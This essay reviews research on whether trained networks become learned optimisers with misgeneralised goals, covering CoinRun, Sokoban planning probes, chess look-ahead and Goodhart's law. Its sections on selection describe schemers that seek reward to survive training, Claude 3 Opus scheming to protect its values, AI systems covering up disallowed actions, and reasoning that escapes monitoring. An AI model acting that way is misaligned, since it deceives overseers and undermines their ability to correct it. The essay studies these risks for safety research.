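A chess engine and a table of solved endgames can produce the same moves in different ways. The engine runs a new search at every move. The table lists the outcome of best play for every position with only a few pieces left. Programmers build it by working backwards from checkmate. They mark the positions where a player is already mated, then the positions from which a player can force one of those, and so on. This enormous search is finished before the game begins, so a player using the table only has to look up the position.

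In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022), Beren Millidge calls the engine's method direct optimisation. Amortised optimisation does the heavy computation in advance, so that each of many later uses takes little. The endgame table is an extreme case, because it stores every answer separately. A trained network learns a general rule from examples, so it can also give answers for positions it has never seen.

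In positions that the table covers, it plays at least as well as any engine and scores at least as many bits on Yudkowsky's measure. Yet Hubinger and colleagues hold that a purely tabular system is never an optimiser. The table and the engine differ in how they handle changes to the position or the rules. The table has no entry for a position with one piece too many, but the engine can still play it. If the rules change so that stalemate counts as a win, a programmer can edit the engine's scoring rule and it will play for stalemate in the next game, but the programmer would have to recompute the table from scratch.

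Millidge argues that the difference between direct and amortised optimisation matters for safety. With enough computation, a direct optimiser can do things very different from anything it did before, whereas an amortised one is limited by how well it generalises from its training. Most machine learning is amortised, but many systems combine the two. AlphaGo uses trained networks to suggest moves and judge positions, and a search to look further ahead. People also seem to combine them, acting from habit in familiar situations and planning in difficult new ones. Millidge expected advanced AI to be a mixture of the two, but mostly amortised.

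Millidge also doubted that networks of the time could easily learn to search during a single pass, because a pass has a fixed number of steps and can't loop. Nobody has shown that search needs loops, though, and the limits of a single pass are less reassuring now. A language model runs a new pass for every token and reads what it has already written, so it can spread a search over thousands of passes, and models now routinely write out long reasoning before they act.

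### When should training favour search?

The 2019 case for learned optimisers rests mainly on variety. Suppose a network faces N kinds of task, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training can supply P bits of optimisation. It can spend them on tuning habits for each kind of task, or on building a search that adds x bits to whatever task comes up. If that search costs f(x) bits to build, the optimisation available for each task is

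(P − f(x)) / N + x

Hubinger and colleagues assume that training settles on the x that maximises this total. For illustration, let P be 1,000 bits and f(x) be 10x².

| Kinds of task | Best amount of search (bits) | Tuned habits per task (bits) | Total per task (bits) | Total without search (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 99.75 | 100.25 | 100 |
| 100 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

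Search is barely worth building for ten kinds of task, but for a thousand it takes the whole budget and does ten times as well as habits alone. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model is crude, and I think its most important assumption is that the tasks have nothing in common.

If a habit that works for one task also helps with others, training doesn't have to be split among as many separate habits, and the advantage of search shrinks.

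Search can also be a compact way to produce complicated behaviour. Directions through one long maze have to list every turn, while a program that solves any maze can be very short. A training process with a strong enough preference for short programs might therefore produce a general maze solver after training on only one maze. This depends on the task having structure to exploit, so search would not help a network learn to label random noise.

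Training a network to predict what people write might also make it more likely to optimise. People plan, so the network may need some way of reasoning about plans, which it could reuse to make its own plans.

A search, however, has to run again on every use, so training that penalises slow answers favours stored answers. In 2019 developers used far more computation to train a model than to run it, which also favoured stored answers. Hubinger and colleagues thought that letting a network save intermediate results would make search easier to learn, and language models can now do so by writing out their reasoning.

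They list other reasons why search might not appear:

- Some tasks are too simple to need it. A few rules are enough for perfect play at noughts and crosses.
- Gradient descent moves in small steps that each have to improve the score, or nearly so. Half a search algorithm may be no use at all, which would leave no path to the whole one.
- Developers can build a search into the system, as they do for chess, and the network then gains less by learning its own.
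- They can also train separate systems on narrow tasks.

These considerations don't give a probability that training will produce an optimiser. Some make it more likely and others less likely, and the model provides no way to estimate f(x) for a real network.

### Objectives that training can't tell apart

If a network does learn to search, its objective only has to produce good behaviour in training. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with cleaning robots. One robot's objective is to sweep dusty floors as often as possible, and it cleans well until it discovers that it can scatter the dust and sweep again. Another's is to collect dust in its vacuum cleaner, and it cleans well until it finds the soil in a potted plant.

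A robot might want as little matter as possible to exist and mistakenly believe that vacuuming destroys dirt. It would clean well only because of this mistake, and would stop cleaning if its world model improved. A network may also learn only an approximation of the training objective because it is too small to represent the objective exactly.

More informative training data doesn't always help. Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. The delay before the reward shows that it depends on the lamp rather than the button press. But a network that maximises button presses behaves exactly like one that maximises lamplight, and training acts on behaviour, so it gives neither an advantage.

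Proxies can even have an advantage, because they save computation. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about having descendants. To see why it shouldn't stub its toe, the child would have to work out that an injury slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Avoiding pain takes much less computation. Penalising slow computation could therefore make learned search less likely, but make any search that did develop more likely to have a proxy objective. Hubinger and colleagues offer evolution only as an analogy, and don't expect it to hold under close examination.

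### CoinRun and other early experiments

The best-known experiments on this problem used small game-playing agents. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. When the coin was moved, the agent ran to the end of the level and missed it.

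*CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels, and the standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of them. An agent can run into the coin by accident, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50% of levels, so the standard agent was only 3.63 percentage points better. ACE, the agent the paper proposes as a solution, reached 71.70%. Varying the training is a simpler remedy, and Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour.

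They found similar failures in other games. An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. In another game, the agent earned rewards by opening chests with keys, and the training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

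To test whether the CoinRun agent was aiming for the end wall, researchers made the wall permeable. The agent ran straight through it all 114 times that it got there. Yet the critic, a component that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The critic is the closest thing in the system to an explicit score, and by its values the agent should have stopped at the wall. Either an objective of getting as far right as possible or a simple habit of moving right would explain why it kept running.

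Langosco and colleagues say that their work doesn't demonstrate learned optimisers, and that an agent can misgeneralise without being one. Their formal definition of goal misgeneralisation uses Orseau and colleagues' comparison between agents and devices, which considers only behaviour. They tested it on artificial paths through a grid. Paths that led efficiently to the goal's old location received a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, compared with 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered at random. This shows that the test can distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence, but not that any search produced the path.

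### Training against rare failures

A few unusual levels may not be enough if the training objective is average reward. Suppose the coin is away from the end in one level out of a thousand. An agent that ignores it loses at most a thousandth of the available reward, so training may never correct the fault. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies an objective based on regret, the gap between the agent's reward and the best possible reward. The objective is to minimise the largest expected regret, so the rare level counts heavily.

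The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises worst-case regret. In its grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, though they didn't always find a policy that met the theoretical standard. The approach also needs levels in which pursuing the wrong goal earns less reward. If the level generator can only put the coin at the end, heading for the end instead of the coin adds no regret.

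### Goals that outlast their training

Modern AI systems go through several stages of training, so a goal learned early might survive into later stages. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tested this with 108 agents in small mazes. Each agent learned to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and most then had a second stage of training with another object. The researchers then tested every agent in mazes on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 attempts per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

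The agents' choices were orderly. Brown and Young used each agent's choices between some pairs of objects to give every object a score, then used the scores to predict its choices between the remaining pairs. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of cases, although nothing in training required consistent choices between unfamiliar objects.

Features from the first training stage kept some of their value after the second, even when the second goal didn't include them. A feature that appeared in both goals became stronger and held back the learning of new ones. For example, an agent that learned to reach a red cross and then a black cross would value black less than if the cross had been new to it. When two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could change the agent's final preferences substantially.

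These results make behaviour outside training more predictable, and Brown and Young built a model that predicts it from an agent's training history. But orderly preferences don't require an internal objective. A network that favours crosses, and favours red things slightly less, would show such preferences without comparing any plans. It is also unclear which features will dominate in a new system. Shape usually outweighed colour in this study, whereas Langosco and colleagues' maze agent, after training on yellow lines, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

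### Is reward the goal?

Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a sufficiently capable agent trained by reinforcement learning need not seek reward for its own sake, as many people had assumed it would. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without the reward. In the methods Turner discusses, the reward determines how training changes the network's parameters. Training strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and these need not represent reward.

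Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, and each press triggers an update that strengthens the robot's tendency to notice rubbish, pick it up and carry it to the bin. Later, the robot learns what the button does. Turner asks why it would seize the button, since training has never strengthened a tendency to seek updates. If the robot cares about clearing rubbish, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would make the robot care about buttons.

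Turner argues that although training selects agents that get high reward, it need not select agents that want reward, because selection favours everything that goes along with reward to the same degree. If an agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red things.

Some algorithms provably end up with a policy that maximises reward, but the proofs assume that the agent explores enough to find it. Turner compares an agent that doesn't explore enough to a person who never tries drugs and so never comes to seek them, even though they could be extremely rewarding.

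This refutes the idea that trained agents seek reward by definition. As a prediction, it is weaker, for a few reasons.

Planning systems are an exception. An agent that predicts the reward of each plan and picks the highest is optimising predicted reward. Turner added a note in 2023 limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without planning. Critics expect highly capable agents to plan.

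The essay acknowledges that training on a wider variety of tasks might also strengthen reward-seeking. An agent trained only on tasks involving rubbish can do well by caring about rubbish, but if it also learns to solve mazes and write sonnets, reward is one of the few things all its successes have in common.

Language models raise a further problem because their pretraining text discusses reward, so reinforcement learning can strengthen existing thoughts about reward. Turner has since accepted this and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously from reinforcement learning.

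*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) takes the worry more seriously, and treats tampering with the reward as a kind of goal misgeneralisation. Cheating alone is not specific enough to be evidence of this. A coding model that wants reward may write the expected test results into its program instead of solving the problem, but so may one that has simply learned to make tests pass.

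### Which motivations does training select?

Mallen and Shlegeris try to put these possibilities into one framework in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). A motivation, in their sense, favours actions that the AI believes will lead to some result. It gains influence if the actions it favours cause training to strengthen it. Their model combines this selection pressure with a prior, which covers everything else that makes some motivations more likely than others.

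Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. If some of the tests are wrong, an agent that only wants to write correct code will lose reward on them. The motivation that the developers intended is therefore not the one that selection favours most. Three others can do as well as possible:

- A fitness-seeker wants reward, or something else closely tied to gaining influence through training.
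- A schemer has a goal beyond training, such as making as many paperclips as possible in the long run. It seeks reward because it needs to survive training to pursue that goal.
- A kludge is a mixture of narrower motivations and habits that together earn the maximum reward, such as passing tests when there are tests and pleasing the reward model otherwise.

An AI that wants reward and a schemer can behave the same way in training but differently afterwards. For example, developers could credibly offer an AI a high reward for doing something harmful. An AI that wants reward would accept, even if this led the developers to retrain it, while a schemer would probably refuse so that it wasn't caught.

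Priors don't settle which kind of system to expect. Schemers are more likely if one simply counts goals, because a vast number of long-term goals would lead to scheming. A prior towards speed favours kludges, because following a habit is quicker than working out how to survive training. A prior towards simplicity may favour a single general motivation. Mallen and Shlegeris don't say how much weight each consideration deserves, so their model is more useful for organising the disagreement than for resolving it.

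As of December 2025, they thought that actual models were still far from maximising reward, and that pretraining substantially influenced their behaviour. At the end of reinforcement learning, many models probably still did not cheat in ways that would have been rewarded, because they had never tried them during training. Other evidence suggests that models' motivations depend on context. Anthropic researchers produced a model that pursued cheating in coding tasks but behaved well in chat. Claude 3 Opus occasionally schemed to protect animal welfare in some situations and its own harmlessness in others, though it may have cared about both throughout.

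Developers also select models by testing them before release. This should remove many bad motivations, but it may miss a schemer that knows how to pass. Repeated training on material similar to the tests can also teach a model to recognise them, and Mallen and Shlegeris think this happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The behavioral selection model works best if the end result of training depends mainly on what earns reward, and less well if the order of events matters. For example, an AI that gets caught cheating early on might never try again, even when a subtler version would earn reward. In Brown and Young's mazes, agents kept traces of old goals and reversing two stages of training could change the outcome, which gives this worry some support. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a 2026 follow-up by the model's author, names a more important omission: an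 AI might change its motivations by reflecting on them.

Even a correct account of selection wouldn't be enough to determine whether a network is an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. Mallen and Shlegeris define motivations by how well they predict behaviour, and count even something as trivial as closing every bracket in a program as a motivation. A network that plans how to pass a test and one that has learned suitable habits are equally fit if they write the same code.

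## Have search and planning been found inside trained networks?

Researchers have to look inside a network to tell whether it plans or relies on habit. They study its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. They have found plans in small networks that play a puzzle game, and have altered those plans. It is harder to show that a network searches in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, which means scoring alternatives on an explicit objective and choosing the best.

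### Probes and interventions

A probe is a simple model, usually a linear one, trained to read some quantity from a network's activations. Suppose two activations are 3 and 1, and a linear probe gives them weights of 2 and −1. Its score is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5, and a high score might mean that a certain box will go right. To find the weights, researchers record activations from many games, note what happened later, and fit the probe to predict it.

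A probe that predicts well shows that the information is present, but the network may never use it. The probe may also be computing the answer itself. The layout of a puzzle largely determines its solution, so a powerful probe could solve the puzzle from activations that only copy the layout. Researchers therefore keep their probes simple and compare them with probes given only the raw input.

In an intervention, researchers change the activations and watch what the network does. Adding the probe's weights to the activations in the example turns 3 and 1 into 5 and 0, which raises the score to 10. If the box now goes right when it would otherwise have gone left, those activations affect the network's choice. An intervention is stronger evidence than a probe, because changing information that the network ignores would have no effect. But a large enough change to the activations can disrupt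 almost any behaviour, so researchers have to compare the result with the effect of random changes of the same size.

Interpretability results can look careful and still be false. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) note that probes and even causal analyses have produced plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights. They compare this to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis seemed to find brain activity that predicted the emotional content of the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against specific alternatives.

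### Planning in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small warehouse. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one against a wall can make the level impossible to finish.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on the puzzle game Sokoban by rewarding it for progress, without giving it the rules or a planning procedure. The network is recurrent, so it carries activations over from one step to the next. It keeps a set of activations for each square of the board and runs its three layers three times before every move. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of levels it had never seen. Another network, with a built-in component for simulating future moves, solved 84%.

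Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to handle new situations, learn from little data and benefit from extra time to compute. Their network, trained on levels with four boxes, did only 3.5% worse with seven. When they made it stand still for a few steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels. A lookup table would gain nothing from waiting, so the network must be computing something during the pause. But it could be running a set of heuristics that take several steps to settle, rather than planning.

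Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a network of the same design. They trained one probe to predict, for every square, which way the agent would next push a box off it, and another to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Either probe could also predict that this would never happen. For each prediction, the probe received only the 32 activations for that square, yet it did far better than a probe given the raw board. When drawn as arrows, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets, with occasional gaps.

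The researchers then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations along the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction to those at the start of the long route. When the routes were for the agent itself, it took the long one in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on which layer they altered, compared with about 30% for random changes of similar size. When the routes were for a box, the intervention worked in 56% to 81% of levels, compared with 4% to 32% for random changes. The random results varied widely, and were probably this high because disrupting one route can be enough to send the agent down the other.

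Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test. They used difficult levels, changed the plan at arbitrary points and made the smallest change to the activations that would raise the probe's score to a chosen value. The table shows how well each probe predicted the future and how often the agent's action changed to match when the probe's reading was changed. Prediction is measured by F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms and is 100 for a perfect probe.

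| What the probe reads | Prediction score | Interventions that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% |

Three of these probes read information that has little effect on the network's behaviour. The direction of the boxes does affect it, and the probe for box direction can predict a box's movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Many interventions on boxes failed because the forced push would have jammed the box. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions for each push, at least one worked 82.5% of the time.

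Bush and colleagues could almost always redirect the agent's own path, but Taufeeque and colleagues rarely could, probably because they used harder levels. In a simple level the agent can take either path, but in a hard one the boxes determine where it has to walk. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped forcing a poor plan on the network, it usually formed a better one and followed it, much as Flint's optimising systems recover from a disturbance.

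The agent also sometimes walks in circles before a move it can't undo. The plan in its activations changes 60% faster during these circles than at other times, so circling seems to give the network time to plan. It learned to do this in training even though every step incurs a small penalty.

### Is the Sokoban network searching?

Taufeeque and colleagues call any sequence of future actions a plan, and reserve "search" for generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. They are confident that the network they studied has plans, and they conclude with low confidence that it doesn't search. They trained a probe to find a value for each plan, but it failed. The benefit of extra thinking time also didn't depend on how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine to solve the same level.

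Bush and colleagues are more inclined to call it search. In their pictures of the network's activations, several routes grow at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, as in a parallel two-way search. In some levels the network begins with an obvious route that is blocked, then drops it for a longer one. They describe this evidence that the network evaluates routes as qualitative, since it consists of selected examples rather than a measurement.

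A follow-up by Taufeeque's group, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), explains how the routes grow. Some activations at each square represent a tendency to move in a particular direction. Connections between neighbouring squares extend routes one square at a time, starting from boxes and from targets. When a route runs into an obstacle, negative activations spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so another route can grow in its place.

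The network therefore generates alternatives and removes those that don't work. Nobody has found a score in it that ranks workable plans, so whether the network meets the search-based definition depends on whether discarding dead ends counts as scoring. Its objective is also hard to locate. Routes grow backwards from the targets, and the network may not need a separate representation of how good it is to fill them.

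The result strengthens the case that capable agents acquire world models, because this network learned for itself where a box goes when it is pushed. In Richens and colleagues' experiment, the agents had been built to contain the models that were recovered from them.

### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search, so it had to suggest a move in a single pass. They chose puzzles that have one best line of play and are hard to judge without looking ahead, then kept only those the network solved.

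Suppose White can give up a knight so that, after Black's forced capture, a rook can deliver checkmate. A network that recognised good sacrifices by their general appearance would have no special need to represent the square where the rook will land. The researchers replaced the activations at single squares with activations from a slightly different position. Doing this at the square where the player's second move would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. By disabling attention heads, the components that move information between squares, they also found some that link the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. A probe predicted the player's second move with 92% accuracy.

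This shows that future moves influence the present choice, but Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares different lines of play. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and takes account of more than one possible sequence. How it does so varies greatly between positions. Considering more than one sequence is closer to search than following a single one, but Cruz's results don't show that the network scores the sequences and chooses the best.

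A network can also look ahead correctly and then play a different move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on "forgotten" puzzles, where the network seems to find the right move partway through its computation but doesn't play it. The study concludes that the look-ahead still works in these puzzles, but learned priors, the network's general sense of which moves tend to be good, override it. So even a clearly identified search mechanism would not be enough to predict what a network does.

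### Gradient descent inside a prompt

Chess and Sokoban networks learn from millions of games, but language models can also learn from a few examples in a prompt, with no change to their parameters. In 2022 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues suggested that these models might do this by running gradient descent internally. Their argument concerns attention layers, which let each token draw on earlier tokens.

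Suppose a prompt contains two examples, in which an input of 1 goes with an output of 2 and an input of 2 goes with 4, and then asks about an input of 3. One way to answer is to fit a line through zero, *output = w × input*. Start with w = 0 and take one step of gradient descent on half the average squared error. With a step size of 0.2, the new slope is

w = 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) / 2 = 1

so the prediction for 3 is 3.

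A simplified attention layer gets the same answer without ever calculating w. It multiplies the new input by each old input to measure how relevant each example is, which gives 3 and 6. It then weights the old outputs by these numbers:

0.1 × (3 × 2 + 6 × 4) = 3

The two calculations agree for any examples, because they multiply and add the same numbers in a different order. A second layer can take a second step, which raises w to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5. The correct answer is 6, and each further step halves the remaining error.

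This proves only that attention layers *can* perform gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues then trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on problems of this kind. A single trained layer behaved almost exactly like one step of gradient descent. Deeper networks matched an improved version that also rescales the inputs between steps.

The match is much less certain for full-size language models. The construction uses simplified attention and a very simple task. Other researchers found that deeper transformers trained on the same sort of task improve their predictions faster than gradient descent, at a rate closer to Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the error. In 2023 Lingfeng Shen and colleagues compared learning from a prompt with real gradient descent in LLaMA, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and found that the two responded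 differently to the order of the examples. A gradient descent step that averages the error over all the examples gives the same result in any order, but a language model's answer can depend on the order of the examples in its prompt.

Where the match holds, the network improves a guess step by step on a definite objective, and I would count that as a simple learned optimiser. It doesn't compare finished alternatives, but neither does the gradient descent that trains the network. However, its objective, fitting a line to the examples, concerns nothing outside the prompt, so it is not the kind that worries safety researchers.

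### Choosing the rhyme first

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that writes one token at a time, looks for a rhyme before it reaches the end of a line of verse. They gave it a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and it wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit".

The researchers trained a second, more readable model to imitate Claude's activations and so break these down into features, patterns that each correspond roughly to one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, before Claude had written any of the second. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" in Claude itself, it wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The planned word also affected the words that led up to it,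 so Claude was building the line towards its ending.

The study found two candidate rhymes and showed that one of them controlled the line, but it didn't find why Claude chose "rabbit" over the other. Claude may have searched through plans, predicting how a line ending in each word would read and picking the better one. But it may also have chosen "rabbit" without any search, because that word's feature was more active after a mention of a carrot.

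Other models don't necessarily plan in this way. Later in 2025, Jatin Nainani and colleagues gave the same poem to Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, and found that it improvised, choosing the rhyming word only when it reached that point in the line. In programming tasks it switched between planning and improvising, even from one token to the next. More recent work at Anthropic found that language models keep a small, changing set of unspoken words in their activations, which name the concepts the model is reasoning with. Often these words are neither copied from the prompt nor about to appear in the answer. A plan could naturally be held there, but holding words in this way is not the same as comparing alternatives.

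### Plans or piles of heuristics?

Some researchers think all these findings are compatible with a much simpler picture. The 2026 essay *llms as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* observes that today's systems don't seem to be the ruthless optimisers its author would have predicted in 2019 for systems this capable. It proposes that a language model is an enormous collection of circuits, each of which does a short calculation and can pass its result to others. In this picture, training selects circuits that work well together, and the model answers a question by finding suitable ones, much like looking up an entry in a table.

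Part of the argument, like Millidge's, is that a single pass allows too few sequential steps for a long search. Adding up 12,288 numbers, the width of the largest original GPT-3 model, takes 14 rounds of pairwise addition, and a pass consists of a limited number of such operations. The essay also cites models' behaviour. They often try one strategy after another without learning much from the details of each failure, and when they cheat, they seem to do so opportunistically and without hiding it carefully.

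Readers raised several objections. One pointed out that logic gates are as shallow as a circuit can be, yet they can be combined into any program, so a system built from shallow parts need not be shallow itself. Another noted that a model passes far more information between tokens than the ten or so bits in each word it writes, because later layers can read the activations at every earlier token. The author had already conceded that long written reasoning might make the argument irrelevant.

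More recent evidence also counts against the claim about cheating. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) lists attempts to cover up disallowed actions among the recent misbehaviour of Claude and other AI systems.

The 2024 essay *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* makes a more careful version of the claim. It defines a heuristic as a simple, local function learned from training data, and it suggests that networks handle new cases by combining heuristics in new ways. It explicitly allows that such combinations may amount to search or planning.

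The Sokoban network repeats simple, local heuristics across the board, such as "if a box will move right from this square, continue from the next one" and "erase a route that has hit a wall". Together they produce something close to a two-way search. Finding heuristics in a network is therefore not evidence against search unless somebody also shows that they don't together perform a search.

A network's performance on unfamiliar problems may be more informative. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the final part of their network, which accepts only boards of the original size, with probes that read the next action from its activations. The rest of the network, trained only on 10-by-10 boards, then solved a 13-by-17 level. This is hard to explain unless the network learned a general method, because a table of solutions for small warehouses would be no use in a larger one.

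### Search in written reasoning

An agent fixing a program may write that the fault is in either the date parser or the cache, test both ideas, rule out the parser and repair the cache. The alternatives, the evidence for each and the choice are all in the text it writes, and the objective is in its instructions. Bush and colleagues compare the way their agent revises its plans with the behaviour of DeepSeek-R1, a language model that learned through reinforcement learning to stop and correct its own reasoning.

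This meets the search-based definition more clearly than anything found in activations. But it is the model and its text together that meet the definition, over thousands of passes. Each pass may still be shallow. A clerk who follows simple instructions on paper can similarly carry out a long calculation without understanding it.

A model's written reasoning may also misrepresent how it reached its answer. When Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a hard problem and a wrong hint, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint and wrote plausible steps that led to it. The steps looked like a search for the answer, but the hint had already determined it.

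Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by altering the text, as they do with activations. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it to see whether its answer changed. It often did on some tasks, but on others the model gave nearly the same answers regardless. So a model sometimes does search for an answer in its written reasoning, but at other times the reasoning has little effect on the answer, and researchers can't tell which is happening just by reading it.

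Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less useful as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Search that models once did in writing may be shifting back to their activations.

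### How much would a full account of a network settle?

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team tried to understand networks completely, by breaking them into components and describing how these combine to produce behaviour. In December 2026 the team announced that it had shifted towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Lindsey explains that safety work already needs interpretability, both to catch misbehaviour that doesn't show in a model's written reasoning and to investigate what causes misbehaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had described a similar change by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier.

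Others are still optimistic about the original aim. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. On this view, earlier networks looked tangled mainly because their designs had fixable faults and the tools for studying them were weak. After ordinary improvements to the design of one well-known image model, at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. Interpretable neurons would help, since the Sokoban researchers worked out how routes grow only after identifying what single activations stood for. But knowing what every neuron responds to isn't always enough to work out what the neurons compute together.

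One well-tested mechanism for comparing plans would be enough to show that a model searches, but researchers would need a nearly full account of what it computes to show that it never does. Even for the Sokoban network, which has 1.29 million parameters, Taufeeque and colleagues could only tentatively conclude that it does not search. The largest language models are about a million times bigger.

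The newer tools mostly reveal what a model is thinking about. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used this method to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. Training rewards a description only for allowing an accurate reconstruction, so the description may be false. The researchers confirmed their findings by other means.

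A tool like this might show that a model represents both "rabbit" and "habit", but not how it chooses between them. To find that out, researchers would have to locate an internal score for each word, lower the higher score and see whether the model switches to the other word.

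## What happens when an imperfect measure is optimised hard?

Developers train a network by searching for one that scores well on some measure, whether or not the network itself searches internally. The measure is nearly always a proxy, a measurable substitute for what the developers want, such as a reward model in place of human judgement or a set of tests in place of working code. A proxy can agree with the real aim for ordinary outcomes but disagree with it for the few that score highest, and optimisation selects those few.

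This problem is known as Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) traces it to the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Neither version specifies how much goes wrong, which depends on the kind of error in the measure. Harder optimisation might bring less improvement than the measure indicates, no improvement, or harm.

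### Selecting on luck

Suppose a company tests job applicants, and each score U is the applicant's ability V plus their luck on the day X. Ability and luck are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An applicant who scores 4 may be very able, very lucky or some of each. Because ability and luck have the same distribution, the score gives no reason to credit one more than the other, so on average each contributes half:

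E[V | U = u] = u/2

If the variances differ, the real share of the improvement is Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

If the company hires the highest-scoring of sixteen applicants, the winning score averages 2.50, because scores have a standard deviation of √2 and the best of sixteen normal draws averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The new employee's ability averages only 1.25, which is half the winning score and about 70% of the 1.77 the company would have averaged using a test with no luck in it. Testing more applicants still helps, because the winner's expected ability rises with the winning score.

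*Embedded Agency* describes this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, since Bayes' rule gives the right discount. Halving every score doesn't change who comes first, but discounting can change it when some scores are more reliable than others. An applicant who scores 3 on a test where luck has a variance of 3 has an expected ability of 0.75. Another who scores 2 on the original test has an expected ability of 1, and so is the better choice.

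### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises all four. *Embedded Agency* illustrates the first with a basketball team that picks players by height, and the same example can illustrate the other three.

- Regressional: the proxy differs from the goal, so selection partly favours the difference. A team chosen by height alone includes some tall people who play badly.
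- Extremal: the relationship between proxy and goal changes at extreme values. Among people far taller than any professional player, extra height is more likely to bring medical problems than better play.
- Causal: the proxy and the goal go together, but raising one doesn't raise the other. Thick-soled shoes make players taller without improving their game.
- Adversarial: somebody games the proxy for their own ends. Applicants who know the rule exaggerate their height.

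### Why the tails matter

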